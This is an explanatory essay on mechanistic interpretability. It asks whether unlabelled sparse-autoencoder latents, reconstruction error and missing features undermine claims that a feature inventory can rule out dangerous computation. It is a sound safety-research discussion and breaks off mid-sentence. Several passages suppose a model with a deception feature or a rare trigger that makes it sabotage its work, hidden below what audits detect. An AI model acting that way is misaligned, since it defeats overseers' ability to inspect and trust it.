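# Whether unexplained dictionary latents undermine claims of a complete feature inventory

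## Feature dictionaries, automated labels and the idea of a complete inventory

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out what happens inside it. One of its main tools since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds a language model's internal activity from a few of them at a time. Researchers have trained SAEs on every layer of some open models and had a second language model write a short description of each dictionary entry. The result resembles a parts list, but some entries never get a description that predicts what they do, and some of the model's activity isn't in the dictionary at all. These gaps don't stop someone from studying a part that is listed, or steering the model with it, but they may be a problem for someone who wants to show that the model contains no dangerous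 parts.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it runs, including those in the residual stream.

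Each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. If each neuron stood for one thing, we could list a model's contents by going through its neurons, but often they don't seem to. In a small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

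The best-known explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with partly aligned directions look slightly active too.

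Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a network small enough to check. They gave it five artificial features, two dimensions to store them in, and the task of recovering the five values $x$ from the two stored numbers $h$:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important of the five features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at roughly a third of its strength. A negative bias $b$ can push this interference below zero, and the ReLU then removes it by setting negative numbers to zero. This method depends on features rarely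 being active together.

Another problem, which Elhage and colleagues also point out, is that nothing ties meaning to the residual stream's individual coordinates. One could multiply the vector by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read it, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates.

The case against neurons as units of interpretation has weakened during 2026, at least for MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its classic examples of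 superposition. It estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which compared 23 open models at the same 2.9% rise in loss, found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

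Returning to neurons would close only some of the gaps in an inventory. A list of neurons has no reconstruction error and can't leave a neuron out. But Cammarata estimates that nobody yet understands about 2–4% of the poles. For someone trying to rule out a dangerous part, that leaves the same kind of gap as having 2–4% of a dictionary's entries unlabelled. A list of MLP neurons also omits whatever the attention layers do.

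### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Suppose features are directions and only a few are active at once. Then it should be possible to find a large set of directions such that a handful of them, added together, reproduce any given activation vector. This is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap way of approximating a solution. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

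$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the result:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Each index $i$ refers to one latent, or dictionary entry. The number $f_i(x)$ is how active the latent is on this input, and the unit vector $d_i$ is its direction. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

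Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. *Position* (2025) bases the penalty on the idea that a dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains few.

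The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with a non-zero activation per token. For example, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) reports an L0 of about 10 to 20 for transcoders (close relatives of SAEs) that reproduce part of the attention computation in GPT-2. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, some SAEs fix the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE does this by keeping the $K$ largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero.

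The two terms of the loss conflict, so the copy is never exact. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. Some of this error comes from the loss itself. Suppose $x$ contains a single feature of strength $a$, and the dictionary has a latent with exactly the right direction. If the latent's activation is $c$, the loss is $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest when $c$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero when $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The SAE therefore understates a strong feature and omits a weak one entirely, even though the dictionary has the right latent. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes related problems in real training, where the penalty shrinks the activations of active latents and the encoder may never activate some latents at all.

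### Why a latent is not a feature

Much of the literature calls latents "features". The two need separate names here, because the whole question concerns the gap between them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set the gap out clearly. They suppose that every activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown vectors $g_1, g_2, \ldots$, the "ground truth network features". They then want a dictionary in which, for every $g_j$, some learned direction $d_k$ satisfies

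$$g_j \approx d_k$$

That "for every" is a completeness claim, which the training loss doesn't test. The loss depends on how well the dictionary rebuilds $x$ and how few latents it uses, and nobody has the list of $g_j$ to compare the dictionary against.

A dictionary can achieve a low loss and still divide concepts differently from the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a model that represents colour and shape separately. If red things in its training text are often triangles, one latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Larger dictionaries also often split one feature into several more selective latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds to only some apostrophes, while other latents respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't".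 It is hard to tell from the dictionary alone whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three. Bricken and colleagues declined to take a position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

The number of latents does not indicate how many features there are. A latent that nobody can label may be a fragment of a feature, a mixture of several features, an artefact of training, or a real feature that people don't recognise.

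### How a language model writes a label

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is too long for people to read through, so another language model labels them. Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023 for neurons. They ran the model under study on a large body of text and recorded where a given latent was active. A second model, GPT-4, received a sample of those passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then tried to predict the latent's activity on other passages from the description alone, which yielded a score for the label. The first latents in their dictionary for layer 1 of a small model got labels such as "parts of individual names, especially last names" and "legal terms and court case references". Another got "actions performed by a subject or object", which predicted the latent's activity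 slightly worse than having no label. The labelling model sees only the text that activates a latent, not the latent's effect on the output, so if a latent mainly pushes the model towards a certain next word, the passages that activate it may show no obvious pattern.

### The argument for enumerative safety

In 2022, before anyone had a labelled dictionary of this kind, Elhage and colleagues explained why a complete one would be useful. They wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. Testing can't establish this because nobody can try every input, but a complete list of the model's features might. The list would supply what they called a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Researchers could then make claims about all features, including that certain kinds of circuit (groups of features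 joined by the model's weights) do not exist. The list would also reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "enumerative safety" for the hope that a complete list could give such a guarantee.

The 2022 paper's argument needs the following premises. The paper states some of them and assumes the others, without laying the argument out as a proof.

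1. The model's activity breaks up into features, and what each feature means does not depend on the values of the others. Elhage and colleagues call this decomposability and think it matters most.
2. Features correspond to directions in activation space. Without this, a dictionary of vectors would be the wrong kind of list. The paper allows that non-linear representations are possible but expects networks to find them inefficient.
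3. Some method can recover those directions from a model in superposition.
4. The method recovers all of them. In a model without superposition one could count the neurons and know when to stop. With superposition, the paper concedes, it is no longer easy to know how many features there are to list.
5. Whoever reads the list can tell what each entry is, at least well enough to spot a dangerous one.
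6. The list still holds on inputs unlike those used to build it. The paper asks for accounts that hold for the full distribution of inputs and beyond it.
7. Knowing the features, and how the weights connect them, settles which circuits the model can run.

Recognising the entries may be the least secure of these. Elhage and colleagues declined, with good reason, to define a feature as something humans understand. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might discover a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist would recognise at first. If features can be like that, a complete list may contain entries that no reader can assess, and the list alone would not show that they are harmless.

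According to a footnote in the paper, finding that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature "isn't quite what we want", because a model that represents the world will have to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can summarise a spy novel, for example, has some representation of lying. The more useful claim would be that all features to do with deception stay out of circuits X, Y and Z. Supporting that claim still requires a complete list of those features, and it also requires tracing what each one connects to.

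The different parts of the remainder challenge different premises. An unlabelled latent is a problem for recognising the entries, and a missing feature is a problem for recovering all of them. Reconstruction error is harder to place. It might consist of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would recover, or of activity that was never a sum of feature directions, which would call the first two premises into question. Elhage and colleagues thought the properties behind those two premises were widespread, but they tested their ideas on toy networks and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

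Full decomposition was the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team for years. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Three strengths of claim

Researchers use dictionaries to support claims of quite different strength, and gaps do not damage them equally.

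The least demanding claim is that a particular feature exists. Bricken and colleagues describe their close studies of individual latents as an existence proof, and the evidence for each latent doesn't depend on the others. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe latent's contribution from the residual stream, the model's prediction of a following "s" weakened most, as expected if the model uses that direction to continue words like "let's". This result would hold even if every other latent in the dictionary were noise.

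A claim that some share of the activity is explained is a claim about a total. Bricken and colleagues make one when they argue that their latents account for a non-trivial portion of the layer. An unexplained item lowers the figure by its own small share but doesn't otherwise weaken the claim. However, the figure doesn't describe the part left over. Elhage and colleagues list this among their open questions, asking how much anyone should believe they understand if X% of a model consists of interpretable neurons.

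"No feature of this kind exists" has a different logical form from a claim that a feature does exist. Let $F$ be the set of all the model's features and $E$ the set that somebody has examined. Reading the labels can establish that nothing in $E$ is dangerous. Extending that conclusion to $F$ requires either $E = F$ or a separate argument about the features outside $E$. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, each of which really is a feature, and all but 100 have good labels. The share of latents explained is 99.9%, and the 100 unexplained ones don't weaken any existence claim. But one of them could be the dangerous feature, which would make the claim of absence false. Until that possibility is ruled out, the claim is unproved and can't serve as a guarantee.

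Even if only 0.1% of the latents are unlabelled, the chance that a dangerous feature is among them may be higher. The chance would be 0.1% if the model had exactly one dangerous feature, equally likely to be any of the 100,000, but a feature's danger may be related to how hard it is to label. A feature that responds only to a rare trigger would be hard to label, because few passages activate it, and ordinary testing would miss the trigger for the same reason. The calculation also leaves out features that have no latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that failing to find a clean SAE feature does not prove that the model lacks the variable, since the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. It also notes that no general theorem shows recovered features to be a model's "unique and complete internal ontology".

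Completeness in this sense doesn't require knowing exactly what every latent represents. To show that a model has no feature of a certain kind, researchers only need to show that each unexplained latent isn't of that kind. If they could show that the 100 unlabelled latents only track a token's position in the text, those latents would not undermine the claim, even without individual labels. Researchers would still have to account for the reconstruction error and for any features the dictionary missed.

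## How much a labelled dictionary leaves unexplained

Three published suites of SAEs cover every layer of at least one open language model. This makes them good for measuring what a labelled dictionary leaves unexplained: the latents without good labels, the reconstruction error and the missing features.

### Three suites that cover whole models

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes SAEs for two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. Each of these places has a dictionary of 16,384 latents and a larger one, with 65,536 latents in the 26-layer 2B model and 131,072 in the 42-layer 9B model. A few layers also have dictionaries of about a million latents. Gemma 2 27B has dictionaries at only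 three layers. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Training it all took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its 256 dictionaries cover 32 layers, four places per layer and two widths (32,768 and 131,072 latents), for a total of about 21 million latents. Each dictionary uses about 50 latents per token. The dictionaries at one of the four places are transcoders, which predict the MLP's output from its input.

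*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released the suite in December 2025. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 260,000 latents, each in two versions, with roughly 10 or 100 active latents per token. Four layers of each model have more versions, with up to a million latents. The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers, because a model can spread one feature over several layers, and a single-layer dictionary may then capture only part of it.

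### How closely the copies match

There are two usual measures of reconstruction quality. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The other measure is delta loss, the rise in the language model's prediction error when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation. Lieberum and colleagues plot both measures against L0 for individual dictionaries, so there is no single figure for the whole suite. FVU was about the same at all three places in a layer, but delta loss was higher for the residual stream. Their explanation is that all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas one MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of it, so even a large error in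 that part changes the stream very little.

Llama Scope reports "explained variance", but it divides the squared error by the full squared length of the activation, not by its spread around the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have a mean squared length of 100, that 80 of this comes from an average vector shared by all tokens, and that the squared error is 5. Explained variance in this sense is 95%, but the FVU is 5/20, or 25%. The SAE can supply the shared part with its constant offset $b_d$, without using any latents. Percentages from Llama Scope and the Gemma suites are therefore not comparable. The loss figures are easier to interpret. When the copy from the 131,072-latent dictionary replaced the residual stream at layer 15, loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model on chat data.

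The error also depends on the text. The Gemma Scope dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, and best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the Europarl result is due to training mainly on English. The Llama Scope dictionaries, trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, had a 12% larger error near the end of documents eight times as long. Neither gap is dramatic, but both are relevant to the premise that the inventory still holds on unfamiliar inputs.

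Neither measure counts missing features. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the larger dictionary has a latent that responds only to Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones is a general latent for historical movements. Nobody looking only at the smaller dictionaries would know that the Brexit latent was missing. Both Gemma papers list measuring how much an SAE misses as an open problem.

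### How a label gets a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system that labels latents from the passages that activate them, as Cunningham and colleagues did. They drew the passages from 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B. They tested each label on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. The activating passages were split equally among ten bands of activation strength, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

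In detection scoring, a model uses a latent's label to predict whether the latent is active anywhere in each of a handful of passages. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marked tokens activate the latent in some passages but not in others. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

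Simulation is the older method, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. The scoring model predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A useless label scores about 0. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. At those prices, scoring all 30 million latents in Gemma Scope would cost about $176,000 by detection and more than $1 million by simulation.

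Scoring methods can disagree about the same latent. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It describes the right kind of word but is too vague about the kind of passage. Across 800 latents, the rank correlation between detection and fuzzing was 0.73, and between detection and simulation only 0.44. Whether a latent counts as unlabelled therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

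The same detection score can mean different things in different papers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of benchmark tests for SAEs, uses a form of detection with a different mix of passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 90 SAEs and describes the procedure. The labelling model writes its description from 15 windows of text, each 21 tokens long. It then gets 14 new windows, four chosen because the latent is active in them and ten chosen at random. Most latents are inactive in most random text, so a model that always answers that the latent is inactive gets about 10 of the 14 right, a score of 0.71. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, where guessing scores 0.5, 0.71 is about average for a Gemma Scope dictionary.

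### What the scores look like

The table below gives the median scores from Paulo and colleagues, with the range for the middle half of the latents in brackets. The two Gemma dictionaries are from Gemma Scope. The team trained its own Llama dictionary, so those scores do not apply to Llama Scope.

| Source of the labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
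| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons per token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16K latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131K latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262K latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |

Labels for trained SAEs carry information, since they score much higher than random labels. The share of latents that count as unlabelled depends on the test and the threshold, so a percentage means little without both. Paulo and colleagues set no threshold and don't report the share of latents below any given score, but the table gives quartiles. In the 16K dictionary, a quarter of latents have detection scores below 0.59, half are below 0.70, and three quarters are below 0.79. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore leave about a quarter of the dictionary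 unlabelled, and a threshold of 0.8 would leave more than three quarters unlabelled. For the 131K dictionary, the quartiles are 0.63, 0.74 and 0.85.

The lenient threshold is not hard to meet by chance. A quarter of the random labels scored 0.58 or higher on detection, so a real label that scores 0.59 has done no better than a random one might.

Published labels go much further than published scores:

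- For Gemma Scope, Paulo and colleagues released labels for three sets of dictionaries on the 9B model, but their paper reports scores only for samples of a few hundred latents. Lieberum and colleagues give human ratings and simulation scores for 131K dictionaries at three of the 9B model's 42 layers, and none for the 2B model.
- For Llama Scope, He and colleagues publish no score that tests a label's predictions. They had GPT-4o describe each latent from its 20 strongest passages and rate the consistency of the pattern from 1 to 5. They did this for 768 latents from three layers, half of them from ordinary ReLU SAEs trained for comparison. About 10% had no discernible pattern.
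- For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues plot detection-style scores for the 1B model only. The dictionaries for the 27B model, the largest in any of the three suites along with its Gemma 2 counterpart, have no label scores in the paper.

The 10% from Llama Scope is not necessarily better than the 25% or more from the Gemma dictionaries, because the two figures measure different things. Llama Scope did not require GPT-4o to predict anything from its descriptions and showed it only the strongest activations, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge.

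Paulo and colleagues found that the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B score worst and that scores are level after that. Dictionaries for MLP outputs score slightly lower than those for the residual stream, and narrow dictionaries score lower than wide ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found that scores rise with width, from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and that having fewer active latents per token (a lower L0) often helps. McDougall and colleagues, however, found that neither width nor L0 significantly affected scores in Gemma 3 1B. The difference may come from the range of L0 values, which went up to 1,000 in SAEBench but only to about 150 in Gemma Scope 2.

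Some kinds of latent also score badly wherever they occur. Latents that are active on many tokens score slightly lower than rarer ones in Gemma 3 1B. Latents that respond to long stretches of text are hard to label from 32-token passages. Latents that matter mainly for their effect on the output can also score badly. One in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but its label has a detection score of only 0.6.

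Some latents activate too rarely to score, since the procedure needs 40 activating passages to write a label and 100 to test it. In the 131K dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents were active on at most 200 of the 10 million tokens, and half of those were never active. With text closer to the model's training data, the figures fell to 15% and 1%. Many of the inactive latents evidently respond to text that the first sample didn't contain.

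### Latents labelled and activity labelled

So far every latent has counted equally, however often it is active. The alternative is to start from an activation and ask what it consists of. Let $L$ be the set of labelled latents and $U$ the set of unlabelled ones. Then for every activation $x$,

$$x = b_d + \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{i \in U} f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error. In words, an activation is the constant offset, plus the labelled latents, plus the unlabelled latents, plus the error. The equation always balances, because the error is by definition whatever the dictionary leaves over. It applies separately at each place where there is a dictionary, and Gemma 2 9B has 126 such places.

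If the model uses a feature that has no latent, that feature has no term of its own. Some of its contribution to $x$ may end up in the error, and some may activate latents for related features, including labelled ones. The labelled term can therefore contain activity that its labels don't describe.

Percentages of variance calculated from the equation do not simply add up, because the directions of different latents overlap. If one labelled and one unlabelled latent are both active with strength 1, their directions have a cosine of 0.5, and there is no offset or error, the squared length of their sum is $1 + 1 + 2(0.5) = 3$. A copy made from the labelled latent alone has a squared error of 1, so that latent seems to explain two thirds of the total. The unlabelled latent also seems to explain two thirds, which makes four thirds altogether. If we instead measure how much the squared error of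 the full copy rises when one latent is removed, each latent accounts for one third. Both calculations are legitimate, so a "share of variance explained by labelled latents" needs a rule for dividing up the overlap.

Counting active latents avoids this problem, although it ignores how strong they are. If latent $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, L0 is the sum of all the $p_i$, and the unlabelled share of active latents on an average token is

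$$\frac{\sum_{i \in U} p_i}{\mathrm{L0}}$$

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, meaning that 60 latents are active on an average token. All but 100 of the latents have good labels. The 100 unlabelled latents are dense, meaning that they are active on a large share of tokens, here 30% each. On an average token, $100 \times 0.3 = 30$ of the active latents are therefore unlabelled. The other 30 come from the 16,284 labelled latents, which are each active on about 0.18% of tokens on average. So although 99.4% of the dictionary's latents are labelled, only half of those active on an average token are.

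A random sample of 500 latents from this dictionary would include only about three of these 100, so the average label score would still look excellent.

Unlabelled latents can make up half of the active latents but supply more or less than half of the vector. If all the directions were perpendicular and the unlabelled latents were typically half as strong as the labelled ones, they would supply 20% of the squared length of the latents' combined contribution. If they were twice as strong, they would supply 80%. A large share of activity also does not mean that the unlabelled latents do anything worrying.

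Real dictionaries can have enough dense latents to matter. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of extremely frequent latents in their Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. To limit dense latents, He and colleagues aimed for fewer than 2% of each dictionary's latents to be active on more than 10% of tokens. With an L0 of 50, at most 500 latents can be that frequent, which is about 1.5% of their smaller dictionaries, so these would meet the target even if every active latent were dense. McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent latents during training and found that an aggressive version of the penalty removes all those above 10%. In a dictionary like that, 100 unlabelled latents could supply at most 10 of the 60 active ones, or a sixth.

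Rare latents produce the opposite mismatch. The 30% of latents that were active on no more than 200 of 10 million tokens amount to about 39,000 entries in a 131K dictionary. Together they account for at most 0.8 of the 30 to 66 latents active per token in these dictionaries. If all of them lacked labels and every other latent had one, the dictionary would be 70% labelled by entries and more than 97% labelled by activity. The percentage of latents labelled therefore can't substitute for the percentage of activity labelled, or vice versa. A dictionary with a high percentage of its activity labelled could still lack a label for a feature with a rare trigger.

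## The view that the remainder could hide dangerous computation

The most pessimistic view of the remainder is that a rare but dangerous feature may have no label, or no latent at all. People who hold this view argue that nobody has grounds for ruling out dangerous features in the remainder, and that such features may be more likely than others to end up there, but they don't claim that it contains any.

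### Why a small gap can still matter

Enumerative safety aims to show that a model will never do certain things. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) called the idea vague and highly speculative. He also pointed out that machine learning normally measures average performance over a set of inputs, which is a weaker standard.

The usual measures of a dictionary are averages too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active on one token in a billion and that leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00000001. Replacing the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with the SAE's copy raised the average loss by 0.162, about 16 million times as much, so nobody could tell from the loss whether the feature was missing.

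*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes a similar point about much larger omissions. An SAE that captures only half of the features, or even a tenth, might increase loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Although this is a hypothesis rather than a measurement, it shows why a small delta loss is weak evidence that few features are missing.

The strength of a latent's activation is also a poor guide to its influence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off each active latent in turn to see how the answer changed. The five latents with the largest effect included one for the Los Angeles Lakers and one for California, which ranked only 70th and 97th by activation strength. The team says it somewhat cherry-picked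 this example, and these latents all had good labels. Still, the example is direct evidence that a small part of the activity can have a large effect on the answer.

### Rare concepts often have no latent

Templeton and colleagues also tested how much of Sonnet's knowledge their dictionaries covered. They had trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the three dictionaries, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively, which leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live ones.

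For the test, the team gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any of the labels specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

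This method may undercount. A borough's latent might have been the sixth most active, or its label might have been too broad. But a second test found a regular pattern that such slips would not easily explain. The team took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each word appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below

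$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data, which could well be enough for a model to learn it. By the rule above, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have an even chance of including it, about 83 times as many as the largest one had. Templeton and colleagues expect the SAE's training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, if the SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept. Computation depends on the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so training an SAE for just one layer would take 83², or about 7,000, times as much.

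Even if the dictionary did learn a latent for the concept, researchers would probably overlook it. A latent that activates once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so the team would almost always have counted it as dead. Labeling it would also be hard, because collecting the 140 activating passages that Paulo and colleagues needed for each latent would take about 140 billion tokens, 14,000 times the size of that sample.

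Templeton and colleagues don't think they found anywhere near all of Sonnet's features, and consider it quite likely that they are "orders of magnitude short". They expect that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model did. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of the newer Claude Mythos Preview, also lists among the limitations that the SAEs may be too small to capture all relevant features.

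The frequency rule comes from words for ordinary things, and nobody has shown that it holds for something like an intention to deceive. Some evidence suggests that it extends beyond language. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that a concept's frequency also affects how well researchers can match it to a latent in SAEs for image models. In one failed match, for birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved showed the attribute.

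Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether a concept needs to be common in Sonnet's training data or in the SAEs', because the two datasets were so similar. If only the SAEs' data matters, researchers could add text about the topics that worry them, but that would help only with dangers they had already thought of.

### Olah's "dark matter"

In July 2024 Olah extended the argument from boroughs to much smaller places. He noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the largest Sonnet dictionary has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model presumably has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, and the missing ones are correspondingly rare. The same reasoning applies to people,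 since Claude can identify Olah but the team was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" latent. There may also be very many features for memorised text.

Olah compares these features to dark matter, and SAEs to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars. Better methods would reveal rarer features, but without a breakthrough, those below some frequency may remain undetected. He adds that their rarity makes them less important. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of what a model does, but not if the aim is to show that it has no dangerous features, because a feature that makes a model sabotage its work on one input in a billion is both rare and important.

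The argument's weak step is inferring that Claude has a feature for an intersection because it can answer a question about that intersection. Templeton and colleagues make this point about their own result. A model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could pick out New York City by combining them. Similarly, it could identify an intersection from features for the two streets. If Claude represents the boroughs without latents this way, their absence from the dictionary doesn't show that any feature is missing.

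The team reports no experiment that tests this reply by checking whether the missing boroughs are combinations of other features. If the reply is right, a complete list of features is more attainable but less informative. The 12 million live latents form about 72 trillion pairs, before counting larger groups. Someone who has read two labels and found both harmless still doesn't know what the model does when both latents are active. The inventory would then have to list which combinations the model uses and what it uses them for.

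### Whether larger dictionaries would find the rest

If rarity is the problem, a larger dictionary is the obvious remedy, and the Sonnet results give some support for it. The two larger dictionaries contain a group of latents about earthquakes that has no counterpart in the smallest. But a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary also split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, such splitting often continues as dictionaries grow.

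Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a mathematical account of how this could happen. They treat training as a problem of sharing out $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and if it gets $n_i$ latents, its loss is $L_i(n_i)$. Training then looks for the allocation that minimises

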